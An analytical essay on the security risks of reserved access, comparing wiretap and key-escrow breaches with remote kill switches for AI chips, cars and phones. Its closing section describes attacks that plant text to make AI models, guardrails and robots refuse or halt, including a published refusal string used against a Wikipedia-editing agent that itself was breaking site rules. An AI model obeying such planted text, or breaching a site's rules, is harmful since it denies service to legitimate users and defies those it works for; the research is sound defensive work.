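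In a much larger case, Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to China, broke into at least nine American carriers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. When the intrusions came to light in 2024, newspapers reported that the group had reached the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. In November 2024, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said the hackers had copied some information covered by law enforcement requests under court orders. According to CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*, a Reuters story from November 2026, officials have alleged that the group stole "telephone audio intercepts" and many call records. ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* cites Anne Neuberger, a White House cybersecurity official under President Biden, who said the group had recorded calls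 of "very senior" political figures.

These statements do not establish that the hackers operated the wiretap systems themselves, as the intruders in Athens did. The hackers could instead have copied files about existing wiretaps, or used their general control of the networks to record calls. It is also unclear how long they were in the carriers' systems before anyone noticed. The group also entered US National Guard networks and went undetected there for almost a year.

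Official findings published in 2026 mostly concern how the hackers got in, and they don't point to the wiretap systems. Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks* says that the group exploited flaws in equipment from the American suppliers Fortinet and Cisco. It also summarises an August report by the House Select Committee on China, which found that three Chinese state carriers still had equipment and connections in American data centres, although regulators had banned them from connecting directly to American networks. These may have given the hackers a way in. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reported that one of the carriers' networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This suggests, but does not prove, that the hackers entered there.

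A report that CISA commissioned in 2022 and kept from the public for four years surfaced in November. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes the report's warning of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American phone networks, including weaknesses in SS7, an old signalling protocol. Senator Ron Wyden argued that earlier publication would have given Congress time to require security standards that could have prevented the hacks. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers had used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but that official and another said the hackers had not used it to gain entry.

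On this evidence, the carriers' wiretap records were a target for the hackers rather than their means of entry. This still counts somewhat against reserved access, because a company that holds no wiretap records cannot lose them. But the hackers also took ordinary call records, which they could have taken even if the carriers had never helped the police with a wiretap.

### Juniper, where an intruder replaced the key

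In December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software of its NetScreen firewalls. Organisations used these devices to run virtual private networks, which encrypt traffic between distant offices. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) examined dozens of versions of the software and found that somebody had made the encryption breakable by changing a few constants.

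The constants belonged to Dual EC, a random number generator designed by the NSA and approved by the US standards agency NIST. Encryption devices make their keys from unpredictable numbers. Dual EC works with two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Anyone can multiply a point by a whole number by adding it to itself repeatedly, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the multiplier from the result. At each step, the generator uses a secret number s to compute the points sQ and sP. It outputs most of the information in sQ and derives its next secret number from sP.

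Now suppose that someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. That person can reconstruct sQ from the output with a little guesswork and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The result reveals the generator's next secret and all the later numbers, including those the device uses to make keys. The output looks random to anyone who doesn't know d. Q therefore acts like the public key in an escrow scheme, and d like the private key that an escrow agent would hold.

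Juniper adopted Dual EC in 2008 with its own Q. It has never explained how it chose that value, and Checkoway and colleagues could not tell whether anyone knew the matching d. A programming error kept the default configuration from running a second generator, which Juniper said in 2013 processed Dual EC's output and made the design safe. In 2012, somebody who could edit Juniper's source code replaced Q with a different value, presumably one whose d they knew. Juniper then distributed the altered software in its official releases for more than three years.

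During that time the intruders could read any vulnerable traffic they intercepted. Checkoway and colleagues demonstrated this by installing their own Q on a NetScreen device and decrypting its connections. The US government was one of Juniper's customers, but the researchers had evidence only from the software, so they could not tell whose traffic the intruders had read.

The cryptographers had mostly warned about the theft of an escrow key. At Juniper, the intruder instead changed the product so that a different key would work, and protecting the original key perfectly would not have prevented this. In the compromise formula, p therefore has to include the chance that someone replaces a key as well as the chance that someone steals it. The new output looked just as random as the old, so neither customers nor Juniper's testers could have detected the change by measuring the output. Checkoway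 and colleagues argue that an attacker would usually have to make far more invasive changes to add such access to a product that had none. They want anyone who proposes an exceptional access system to show that nobody could subvert it in this way.

There are two reasons to be cautious about using Juniper as a precedent. First, nobody has shown that the company meant to give any authority access to its customers' traffic, and Checkoway and colleagues say only that the design was "in effect" an exceptional access system. Second, an intruder who can edit a company's source code has many other ways to compromise its products. By April 2013 somebody had added a hidden password to the same software, which gave full control of a firewall and had nothing to do with Dual EC. Dual EC mainly made the eavesdropping much easier to conceal.

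### How often does it happen?

None of these cases involved the theft of an escrowed decryption key. Governments abandoned key escrow before many people used it, so there were few such keys to steal. The closest parallel that Abelson and colleagues mention is a 2011 theft from RSA, a private security firm. The thieves took the secret starting values behind the login tokens that RSA sold to other organisations. This shows that even a security firm can lose a central store of secrets, but one theft does not show how often this happens.

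Wiretap systems are a better source for estimating the rate p, because carriers have run them for decades. The estimate would be the number of breaches divided by the number of system-years, which is the total years all the systems have run. The known breaches give a rough numerator, but there is no public count of system-years. The US government does publish the number of wiretaps, which Blaze gives as 3,194 in the report for 2010, but this measures how often police used the systems rather than how many systems there were.

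Some invented denominators show how much this matters. Suppose that 100 wiretap systems have each run for twenty years, which makes 2,000 system-years, or that 1,000 have, which makes 20,000. Athens and Salt Typhoon count as two breaches, or as ten if each of the nine American carriers is counted separately. The count of ten may be too high, since it assumes that the hackers reached wiretap material at all nine carriers. But if nine out of ten breaches never come to light, ten known breaches would mean 100 in total.

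| Breaches | Annual rate with 100 systems | Annual rate with 1,000 systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.5% |

The highest rate in the table is 500 times the lowest. Over twenty years, a single system would have a 64% chance of a breach at the highest rate and a 0.2% chance at the lowest. Either figure is consistent with the public record.

Some breaches may well have gone undiscovered. Investigators found the Greek taps because the intruders bungled an update, and Juniper took more than three years to notice the changes to its code. More careful intruders might have escaped notice. Prevelakis and Spinellis called major network break-ins "exceedingly uncommon" in 2007, which looks dated after the breaches at the nine carriers, but they added that such crimes are hard to investigate. The record is also biased in the other direction, because critics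 of exceptional access collect cases in which something went wrong, and hardly anyone writes about a wiretap system that has worked without trouble for twenty years.

As far as anyone knows, most wiretap systems have no reported breach. Defenders can reasonably cite this record, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. If one system has run for twenty years without a breach, and its operator would certainly have noticed one, then at 95% confidence we can rule out only annual breach probabilities above about 14%. (At 14% a year, the chance of twenty clean years is about 5%.) A hundred systems with equally clean records would lower that limit to about 0.15%, or to about 1.5% if their operators notice only one breach in ten.

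There is firmer evidence that these systems have flaws than that attackers have exploited them. Abelson and colleagues report that the NSA tested telephone switches built to comply with wiretapping requirements and found security problems in all of them. They also cite an IBM researcher who showed in 2010 that a Cisco design for lawful interception was insecure. Several European carriers were using insecure versions by then. Most such systems therefore probably have weaknesses, but a weakness leads to a breach only if someone finds it before engineers fix it and wants the access it gives.

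The record supports the claim that, among many wiretap systems, at least one breach is almost certain. If each system had a 0.05% chance of being breached each year, 1,000 systems would suffer about ten breaches in twenty years, but any particular system would have only about a 1% chance of being breached. People who say that attackers will always get in often mistake the near-certainty of a breach somewhere for the risk to a particular system.

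An average rate of compromise can still understate the risk to the most valuable systems, because attackers choose their targets. The intruders in Athens wanted to listen to a prime minister, those at Google apparently wanted to protect spies, and Salt Typhoon targeted a presidential candidate's phones. Anyone who builds a mechanism that a foreign government would value as highly should assume an annual probability of compromise well above the average, even though nobody knows the average.

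## Which parts of the argument carry over to a mechanism that can only stop?

The intruders in Athens, at Google and at the American phone carriers wanted information. A stop-only mechanism would have given them none, so those cases are poor evidence of how often anyone would attack such a mechanism. The cryptographers' premises are more useful because each comes with a reason. A premise carries over to a stop-only mechanism if its reason holds for any power that a third party keeps over someone else's machine, but not if the reason is that data must stay secret.

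### Two ways to stop a chip

What an attacker could achieve depends on how the stop works. In the simplest design, a chip runs until it receives a signed stop command. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, point out that the chip's owner can block this command, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip. They consider an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch.

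*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes such a licence-renewal design. It spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block performs a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data, and keeps an allowance that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To raise the allowance, the block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, probably through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a private key, and the block checks the signature with a public key wired into the circuit. Every operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working when it reaches zero. Nobody can reuse an old licence, because it was signed for a different random number.

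Ansari (2026) reviewed twenty proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and called this the most detailed design for a hardware kill switch. Ansari also judged that such switches still need research and have no working prototype.

A chip that waits for a stop command and a chip that waits for a licence fail in opposite directions:

| Event | Chip that halts on a stop command | Chip that needs renewed licences |
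|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the private key | The thief can halt every chip that accepts the command | The thief can keep chips running without permission, but cannot halt them |
| Someone destroys every copy of the key | Nobody can stop the chips | The chips stop for good when their allowances run out |
| Someone cuts the connection | Stop commands do not arrive, and the chips keep running | The chips stop when their allowances run out, unless licences reach them some other way |

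A hacker who steals a key can therefore switch everything off only under the command design. With licence-renewal chips, an attacker who wants an outage has to destroy the keys or cut the chips off from the authoriser. This may be no harder, since cutting a connection does not require a valid signature.

### The premises, one by one

| Premise | Does it depend on secret data? | Verdict for a stop-only mechanism |
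|---|---|---|
| Reserved access creates a new path | No | Carries over. The path leads to an outage instead of to plaintext, and the owner cannot close it. |
| The path adds complexity, and with it flaws | No | Carries over in a weaker form. Checking a signature is a fairly simple job, but a mistake in hardware is very hard to repair. |
| Keys concentrated in one place attract attackers | No | Carries over in full. A single key or authoriser may control every chip. |
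| Insiders abuse their access | No | Carries over. An insider has no secrets to sell, but can sell an outage. |
| Escrow destroys forward secrecy | Yes | Fails. Stopping a machine exposes nothing from the past, although a long-lived key still endangers the future. |
| Covert use hides abuse | Mostly | Largely fails. The victims notice an outage, but not the theft that comes before it. |

The table omits two premises, one about hurried officials and one about conflicting national demands. Neither requires secret data, but their strength depends on how the authority stores its key and which governments share control of it.

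The premise about complexity changes most. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues wrote that "simple requirements can yield simple solutions", and gave a door lock as an example. Police access had complex requirements. A mechanism that can only stop a chip is closer to the door lock. Petrie estimates that one security block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. The rest of the system is more complex, because someone has to run the licence service, guard the keys and carry messages to and from every block on every chip.

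An attacker normally has to succeed only once, but under Petrie's design, someone who wants to run an unlicensed chip has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A saboteur still needs to succeed only once, because a fault in any part of the chip can spoil the whole computation. The large number of blocks also raises the risk of accidental failure. If each of 10,000 blocks had an independent one-in-a-million chance of jamming shut in a given year, about 1% of chips would fail that way each year. The one-in-a-million rate is invented, but it shows how reliable each block would have to be. Petrie accepts that flawed blocks could stop legitimate work and expects to control the risk with the techniques chipmakers already use for their other circuits.

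The mixed record of existing security hardware carries over only in part. Ansari cites Intel's SGX, which walls off part of a processor to protect the code and data inside it, and lists attacks on it such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. Some attacks extract a secret by measuring the hardware's timing or power use, but Petrie's main design stores no secret on the chip for them to extract. Others disturb the voltage so that a circuit skips a security check, and these could work against a security block too. Nvidia's objection that nobody can patch a circuit applies to any such flaw.

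The premise about concentrated targets carries over unchanged. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues gave the example of the US Office of Personnel Management. Many federal agencies lost sensitive data because they all relied on its insecure systems. The chips in a country could likewise all rely on one authoriser. How attractive that authoriser is as a target depends on what the 1997 report called scope, meaning how much an attacker gains by compromising a key-recovery agent's key. Scope can vary widely even within one commercial product. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an AI agent needs to work. An operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and an attacker who hijacked only the power to end one session would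 gain very little.

Insiders pose much the same danger to a stop-only mechanism as to exceptional access. According to Abelson and colleagues, insiders at Telecom Italia seem to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including politicians, judges and journalists, apparently for money and possibly through blackmail. An employee of a stop authority would have no recordings to sell, but a competitor or a criminal might pay for an outage. In a licence-renewal design, the employee could cause one just by delaying some renewals, and the delay could pass for a technical fault.

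Forward secrecy is the only premise that fails completely, because it protects past communications, and a stop command can't affect a computation that has already finished. Two related problems remain. An attacker could record a genuine stop command and resend it later, unless each command includes something that prevents its reuse, as the random numbers do for Petrie's licences. Somebody also has to keep the private key safe for as long as the chips are in service. Abelson and colleagues identified this in 1997 as one of the two essential elements of every key recovery system. The other was covert access to plaintext, which a stop-only mechanism lacks.

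Covert access removes the owner's vigilance as a safeguard, but a stop largely restores it, because owners notice when their machines halt. An authority can also rehearse a stop openly. But a stop key can be stolen as silently as a decryption key, and the owners may not learn of the theft until the day of the attack.

The owner is also less likely to notice an attack if the mechanism can slow a chip as well as halt it. Ansari describes a RAND proposal under which a chip with an expired licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. Anyone would notice a drop that large, but if the mechanism allowed smaller reductions, an attacker could slow a rival's chips by 5% for months and the rival might blame a fault.

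### What a thief gains

In 1997, Abelson and colleagues drew a comparison that fits a stop key closely. Some government proposals tied key recovery to certification authorities, organisations that vouch for the owner of a public key by signing a certificate. Abelson and colleagues replied that the link made no technical sense. A certification authority never learns its users' secret keys. If someone steals the authority's own key, "the only direct damage" is that the thief can forge certificates, whereas someone who steals a recovery agent's secrets may be able to expose every user's secrets.

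A stop key resembles the certification key because it signs messages rather than decrypting them. A forged certificate can still do harm indirectly, once somebody trusts it and, for example, sends a password to a false bank. The 1997 report describes a thief who steals a police officer's signature key and uses it to forge requests for many other people's keys. In 2015, Abelson and colleagues noted that the malicious programs Stuxnet and Duqu 2 had relied on signing keys issued to legitimate companies. The damage a stolen signing key can do therefore depends on how people and machines respond to a valid signature. If a chip responds to a signed stop command only by halting, a thief with the key can only halt it.

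Objectors to kill switches could also quote the 1997 report's remark that the risks of new paths and concentrated targets arise with encryption, "but perhaps even more intensely" with cryptography used for authentication, which proves who sent a message. The remark concerns stored copies of users' own authentication keys. A thief who obtained them could impersonate the users and forge their signatures, perhaps on contracts or payments. Abelson and colleagues saw no legitimate reason to keep such copies, since a user who loses a signing key can revoke it and get another. The remark does not apply directly to a stop key, which does not let anyone impersonate the chips' owners, but it does show that a key can be dangerous without decrypting anything.

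A false stop is also easier to detect and undo than the theft of a decryption key. Someone with a stolen key can read messages, old and new, for years without alerting anyone, and changing the key protects future messages but not the ones already read. After a false stop, the operators know at once that something is wrong. Work they had already finished and saved is safe, and the authority can often restart the machines with a command or a new licence.

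Restarting the chips is not enough if a thief has copied the stop key, because the thief can send the command again after every restart. The authority also has to make the chips accept a different key, which is impossible if the manufacturer has wired the public key into the circuit, as Petrie proposes for his licences. Wiring it in does, however, prevent an attacker from substituting another key, as somebody did at Juniper.

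Some mechanisms would do permanent damage. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* includes an optional tamper defence that blows microscopic fuses and ruins the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a thin layer of reactive particles on the chip's surface that a stored electric charge can ignite. An attacker who could trigger such a defence remotely would not need to steal anything else, because the false stop could be as irreversible as a leaked secret. Petrie and colleagues therefore keep their tamper response separate from the part of the chip that receives messages, so that nobody can set it off remotely.

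In one respect a stop key is worse than a decryption key, because a thief can do damage with it more easily. A thief who wants to read messages has to obtain the encrypted messages as well as the key, and then find the valuable ones. If every chip accepts the same stop command, a thief with the key can halt all of them at once with a single broadcast.

Simultaneous failure is much more harmful than the same amount of downtime spread over a year. Suppose each of 100,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI, is out of service for 48 hours a year at random times. On average about 550 are down at any moment, and if the failures are independent, the number almost never reaches 700. An operator with 700 spares would hardly notice. If all 100,000 fail during the same 48 hours, the total downtime is the same, but the spares are useless because they have stopped too.

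Someone who steals a stop key may be able to extort victims without sending the stop command. The thief can sign a harmless message with the key, and the victims can check the signature with the public key and confirm that the threat is real. Paying does not remove the danger, because the thief can keep a copy of the key. The rightful holder can also make threats, and protecting the key from thieves does not prevent that. Ansari considers threats by the rightful holder the main objection to remote disablement, and warns that it would create "a single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states would refuse to accept.

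### What a false stop would cost

Suppose that a false command stops 100,000 accelerators for 48 hours, and that each would otherwise have rented for $2 an hour. Both the number and the price are assumptions. The lost rental value is

100,000 × $2 × 48 = $9.6 million

The same accelerators would bring in about $1.75 billion in a full year, so the outage costs roughly half a percent of annual revenue. If lost rent were the only harm, a false stop would be an expensive nuisance.

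The loss could be far larger, because customers rent accelerators for work that is worth more to them than the rent. If each $2 of computing supported $20 worth of services, the same outage would destroy $96 million of value. Some services may also have no substitute. A company whose cloud provider fails can normally move its work to another provider, but not if the second provider's chips have accepted the same command. Nvidia's list of machines that contain its processors also includes MRI scanners and DNA sequencers, and restarting a scanner would not undo the harm to a patient whose scan came too late.

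After the attack, the main thing anyone can still change is how long recovery takes. Recovery within an hour would limit the rental loss to $200,000, while a 30-day outage would cost $144 million. The harm to dependent services may grow faster than the rental loss, since a hospital can postpone scans for an hour much more easily than for a week.

To recover, the authority has to establish that the stop was false, shut the thief out and reach every machine to restart it. If technicians had to visit the machines and could restore 500 accelerators an hour, restoring all 100,000 would take 200 hours. The average accelerator would be down for 100 hours, and the rental loss would come to $20 million. In the worst case, nobody can restart the chips, for example because someone has destroyed every copy of a licence key. Replacing all 100,000 accelerators at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $3 billion,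 about 300 times the loss from the 48-hour outage.

Licence-renewal chips have some protection against short interruptions. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection. Chips that renewed a three-day licence every day would always have at least two days left, and could run through a 48-hour network failure. But a chip loses its remaining licence time whenever it restarts, so a power cut during the network failure would still stop it. Longer licences also delay an intended stop, which might take up to three days with a three-day licence.

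Petrie and colleagues propose a different safeguard they call a baseline ruleset. A chip without a valid licence would still perform permitted work, such as running a model that the authorities had already approved as safe. Many services that depend on these chips might then survive a false stop. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the baseline rules later, because owners would have little reason to install the correction.

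### The stop-only condition

These differences between a stolen decryption key and a stolen stop key last only as long as the mechanism can only stop the system. Defenders of chip controls rely on a similar condition, as the CAIS Action Fund does when it rejects the comparison with Clipper. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, argued in January 2024 that chip licences do not need secret monitoring or insecure "back doors". That is true of some designs, but in December CNAS itself acknowledged that chip mechanisms cover a broad range, "with both desirable and undesirable possibilities".

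Petrie's design comes close to meeting the condition. One of its goals is that nobody should be able to use the security blocks to "secretly exfiltrate data from chips or manipulate computations". The blocks accept only licences and send out only random numbers, but a dishonest manufacturer could replace some of those numbers with encrypted data, which looks just as random, as the altered output did at Juniper. Petrie estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers for each round of licences, and admits that this may worry people who run data centres with no outside connection. Ten kilobytes is too little to smuggle out a large AI model, but it is enough for about 300 encryption keys of 256 bits each.

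A buyer cannot rule this out by watching the chip run. Petrie recommends auditing the design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and checking that they match it. Sampling works well against widespread tampering. If 1% of chips were altered, inspectors who examined 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If only one chip in 10,000 were altered, the chance would be about 3%. An attacker targeting a single data centre could alter very few chips and expect to escape notice.

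Designers can also add features that make a mechanism do more than stop a chip. Petrie suggests that later versions could issue licences for particular AI models or approved tasks, and keep a log of what each chip has computed. To enforce such a licence, the chip would have to identify the work it is doing, so the mechanism would handle information about the owner's data. It may still keep that information private, but its defenders could no longer argue that it has nothing to reveal.

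The fuller system that Petrie and colleagues propose places a second processor, called a guarantee processor, between the AI chip and everything outside it, where it can read all data going in or out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a version with direct access to the path the AI chip's data travels along. The guarantee processor would also need firmware updates, perhaps every three months, and would block the chip if the owner failed to install them.

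This system has a legitimate purpose, to let a country or company prove how it uses its chips without revealing its models. Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open to inspection, and suggest that several states might have to approve any change to the rules. These are serious protections, but like those Ozzie proposed for his vault, they protect a path to the data. Anyone who got a malicious update approved could use the guarantee processor to eavesdrop.

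If the command channel can install code or read memory, the cryptographers' original argument applies in full. An attacker can copy data while the machine appears to work normally, so no outage alerts the owner. The copy may include old records and the weights of a model that took months to train, and restarting the machine won't undo the theft. Malicious code could also make the chip ignore later commands from the authority. The 1997 report warned that the risks grow if one key serves more than one purpose. A vendor that used the same key to sign stop commands and firmware would break the stop-only condition, even if the stop command itself could only stop the chip.

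## What has happened to remote-stop systems already in use?

Carmakers, car dealers and phone makers have sold machines with remote stops since at least the 2000s, and their experience is the nearest thing to a test of the arguments about stop keys. Bruce Schneier's *I've Seen the Future, and It Has a Kill Switch* (2008) described the likely problems fairly early and listed several remote stops that were then planned or proposed. OnStar, an in-car communications service, would soon let police shut off a car's engine. Buses were getting the same feature, and the Pentagon wanted one for aircraft. Microsoft had applied for a patent on devices that would respond to broadcast commands, so that phones would switch to vibrate in a restaurant and cameras would not work in a locker room.

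Schneier thought this required "a nearly flawless hierarchical system of authority". He asked who would have the authority to limit other people's devices, how they would get it, and whether an owner could override them. A burglar might broadcast a ban on photography to switch off a security camera. He assumed the controllers would "inevitably fall into the wrong hands", but did not say when.

His main target was the media industry, which he suspected of wanting to control copying. He allowed that closed, specialised systems such as OnStar, avionics and military hardware would be comparatively easy to get right. The hard cases were open-ended systems with many manufacturers and many kinds of authority. An AI chip that takes stop commands from a single authority looks more like one of the closed systems.

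### A car dealer in Austin

Twenty months later, a closed system of this kind failed in Austin, Texas. The Texas Auto Center sold cars on credit and put a small unit under each dashboard to use against buyers who fell behind on payments. Staff logged in to a website, and a pager network carried their commands to the car. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Disgruntled employee accused of remotely disabling over 100 cars*, the unit could sound the horn or keep the engine from starting, but it could not stop a car already moving.

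In February 2010 the dealership laid off a 20-year-old employee and closed his account. Police said he got back in with a former colleague's password (Carlton, *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*, 2010). According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (2010), the intruder first searched for particular customers, then found a list of all 1,100 whose cars had the unit and worked down it alphabetically. More than 100 drivers found that their cars would not start or their horns would not stop honking.

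The man still had an insider's access because the website accepted a valid password from anyone who typed it. He did not need to steal a signing key or break into the pager network.

A false stop is easy to notice, but the people who notice it may not realise it is an attack. In mid-February the dealership's staff saw odd changes in their records, including a 2009 car whose buyer was listed as the dead rapper Tupac Shakur. Then customers began to call, and the dealership assumed the cars had mechanical problems. Next the staff found that someone had ordered $130,000 worth of parts and equipment from the company that made the units. The trouble ended only when the dealership reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010).

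According to Carlton, police traced the intruder through an internet address in the access logs and arrested him on 17 March. The episode therefore lasted about a month at most. During that time, drivers disconnected their batteries to silence the horns, called tow trucks and lost pay because they could not get to work.

The dealership promised extra precautions, and lenders went on using such devices. Twelve years later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, was still finding violations. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 28, Fall 2022* (2022) lists devices that interfered with driving among unfair and deceptive practices by companies that manage car loans. Examiners found that some of these companies had activated the devices on borrowers who were not behind with their payments, according to insideARM's *CFPB Focuses on Junk Fees, Credit Reporting, and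 COVID-19 Relief Funds*. Stricter control of passwords would have kept the man in Austin out, but it would not prevent an authorized lender from stopping the wrong car, whether by mistake or on purpose.

### Phones

California required kill switches on smartphones to reduce phone theft. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 962* (2014), which the governor signed that August, covered every smartphone made on or after 1 July 2015 and sold in the state. Each phone had to come with hardware or software that could make it useless to a thief, and the rightful user had to be able to undo the lock. Phones would prompt their owners to turn the feature on during set-up, as iClarified noted in *Governor Signs Bill Requiring All Smartphones Sold in California to Have Built-In* (2014). The law reached beyond California, because manufacturers indicated that most phones sold in the United States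 would meet the standard, according to CalWatchdog's *Smartphone kill-switch mandate takes effect* (2015).

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, opposed the bill with arguments similar to those later made about chips. EFF (2014) told an Assembly committee that the bill did not make clear who could activate the switch, and that others could exploit it, "including malicious actors or law enforcement". An existing statute limited official use, but EFF replied that the bill would make it technically possible to disable every phone sold in California, and that the statute would provide a legal procedure for doing so. Owners could opt out, but EFF pointed out that people rarely change default settings.

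EFF's letter called the phone switch a "backdoor" eleven years before Nvidia's post, though it was the kind of feature that Nvidia considers harmless because the owner controls it. EFF doubted that anyone could easily build a switch that only the owner could use. Apart from the risk of attack, it also feared that a mandate would lock in a worse anti-theft tool than those Apple and dozens of other providers already offered. In a separate post, EFF wrote that it almost always opposes bills that mandate a technology.

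Criminals had already used one of these tools against its users. In May 2014, three weeks before EFF's letter, attackers locked the iPhones and iPads of owners who were mostly in Australia and displayed a message, signed "Oleg Pliss", demanding up to $100 to unlock them. The attackers had signed in to the victims' Apple accounts and used Find My iPhone, the feature for locking a lost phone. Apple said nobody had breached its service and told the victims to change their passwords.

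Owners who had already set a passcode could unlock their phones by entering it, because the remote lock could set a new passcode only on a phone that had none. Other owners had to get help from Apple or erase the phone and restore it from a backup. Apple kept the feature, and so did nearly everyone who used it. The attackers had hijacked accounts one at a time, and each account let them lock only one owner's devices.

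Consumer Reports estimated that the number of phones stolen in the United States fell by about a third, from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014. The California law cannot explain this fall, since it took effect only in July 2015. A more likely cause is Activation Lock, which Apple introduced in September 2013 to prevent anyone from setting up a stolen iPhone without the owner's password.

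Police figures from New York also suggest that the lock deterred thieves. Robberies of Apple products there fell by 19% in the first five months of 2014, compared with a year earlier, while thefts of Samsung phones, which mostly lacked such a lock, rose. The rise in Samsung thefts suggests that some thieves merely switched brands, in which case the fall in robberies of Apple products overstates the benefit. The figures are fairly good evidence that a kill switch can reduce theft, but they don't show that the state needed to require one.

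### Safety filters that anyone can trigger

AI systems already contain a kind of stop. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many operators add a guardrail, a separate filter (often another AI model) that checks the model's inputs and outputs. An attacker who can make the model refuse, or trigger the guardrail, can deny service to legitimate users. The attacker needs no password, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text. Anyone who can write something the model will read can try to stop it. Like Poland's train stoppages of 2023, which used an unauthenticated radio signal, these attacks show what happens when a stop requires no authentication, but they do not test a stop reserved for an authority.

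*Machine Against the RAG* (2024) studied systems that look up documents before they answer, and found that a single planted document could make such a system refuse a particular question. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed how an attacker could target one user by repeatedly causing the safeguard to mistake that person's legitimate requests for unsafe ones. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) combined the two ideas, using planted text to trigger the guardrails when a user asks one of the questions the attacker has chosen.

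The most detailed measurements concern robots. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) simulated a household robot controlled by a model that receives camera images and a transcript of nearby speech. They added short safety warnings to the transcript, like those an attacker might play through a hidden loudspeaker. In conversations with several turns, the attack halted the robot in up to 98.3% of trials. Single warnings were much less effective: averaged over all four models and all defences, the best phrase succeeded in about a third of trials. Most reports of a specific hazard succeeded in fewer than 5%, partly because the model could check them against the camera images. Two different warnings were two to four times as effective as the same warning repeated, apparently because the models treated them as independent confirmation.

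Steinberg and Gal also tried seven sets of instructions, most of which told the model to be more sceptical of what it heard. Every set that reduced the attacks also made the robot less responsive to real hazards, and the strongest eliminated that response. Some also interfered with the work when there was no attack. One model responded unproductively in 10% to 60% of trials without a false warning, depending on the instructions. Changing the route of the commands helped with fewer side effects. When the operator's orders came through a separate text channel, the attacks succeeded 2% to 4% of the time on average, compared with 5% to 14% when the orders too came through the microphone. These results come from single decisions about computer-generated scenes, so they don't show how often a physical robot in a real house would stop.

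A guardrail can also deny service by taking too long. *From Shield to Target* (2026) describes planted text that makes a guardrail reason at great length. The guardrail processed 13 to 63 times as much text as usual when tested alone, and in complete systems the delay grew by up to 148 times. If several agents share a guardrail, one planted document can delay all of them. Some systems let an agent's actions through when the guardrail exhausts its resources, and in those systems the attack also removes the safety check.

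Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, studied the same weakness from the defender's side. They put stop signals on web pages so that a website's owner could halt a malicious AI agent without access to the computers running it. Their benchmark has 550 harmful requests and 250 ordinary tasks, and the agent meets the signal on the second page it visits. Success varied widely with the model behind the agent. All four kinds of signal they tried also interfered with harmless agents, and they acknowledge that a signal that halts every agent that reads it would be a denial-of-service attack on legitimate users.

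Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a string of characters that made Claude refuse, so that programmers could test how their software handled refusals. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, warned that anyone who could get the string into Claude's input could halt it. Claude would then keep refusing as long as the string remained in the stored conversation.

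In March 2026 a Wikipedia editor used the string against TomWikiAssist, a Claude-based agent that had been writing articles in breach of the site's rules. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent fell silent. Another editor's attempt the following week had no effect, and changes in the published code suggested that the operator had altered the agent in between. Gizmodo reports only that the kill switch did not work, which may refer to the second attempt.

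The agent's blog post about the episode, *The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), resembles the story from Austin. The agent says that its sessions ended without an error message whenever they fetched the Wikipedia page, and that finding the reason took twelve hours. The log showed violations of Anthropic's usage policy, so the agent's own behaviour was suspected first. The operator eventually fixed the problem by filtering out the string and clearing the history of earlier sessions. The twelve-hour figure is somewhat uncertain because an AI wrote this account of its own breakdown. By May 2026 Anthropic had changed Claude so that the string no longer worked, and the company's models remained in use throughout.

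Malware writers have tried the same trick. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) relays an analysis of spyware that begins with text about nuclear and biological weapons. The text does not affect how the program runs, and whoever wrote it apparently hoped an AI scanner would refuse to read further. Conventional detection methods still worked.

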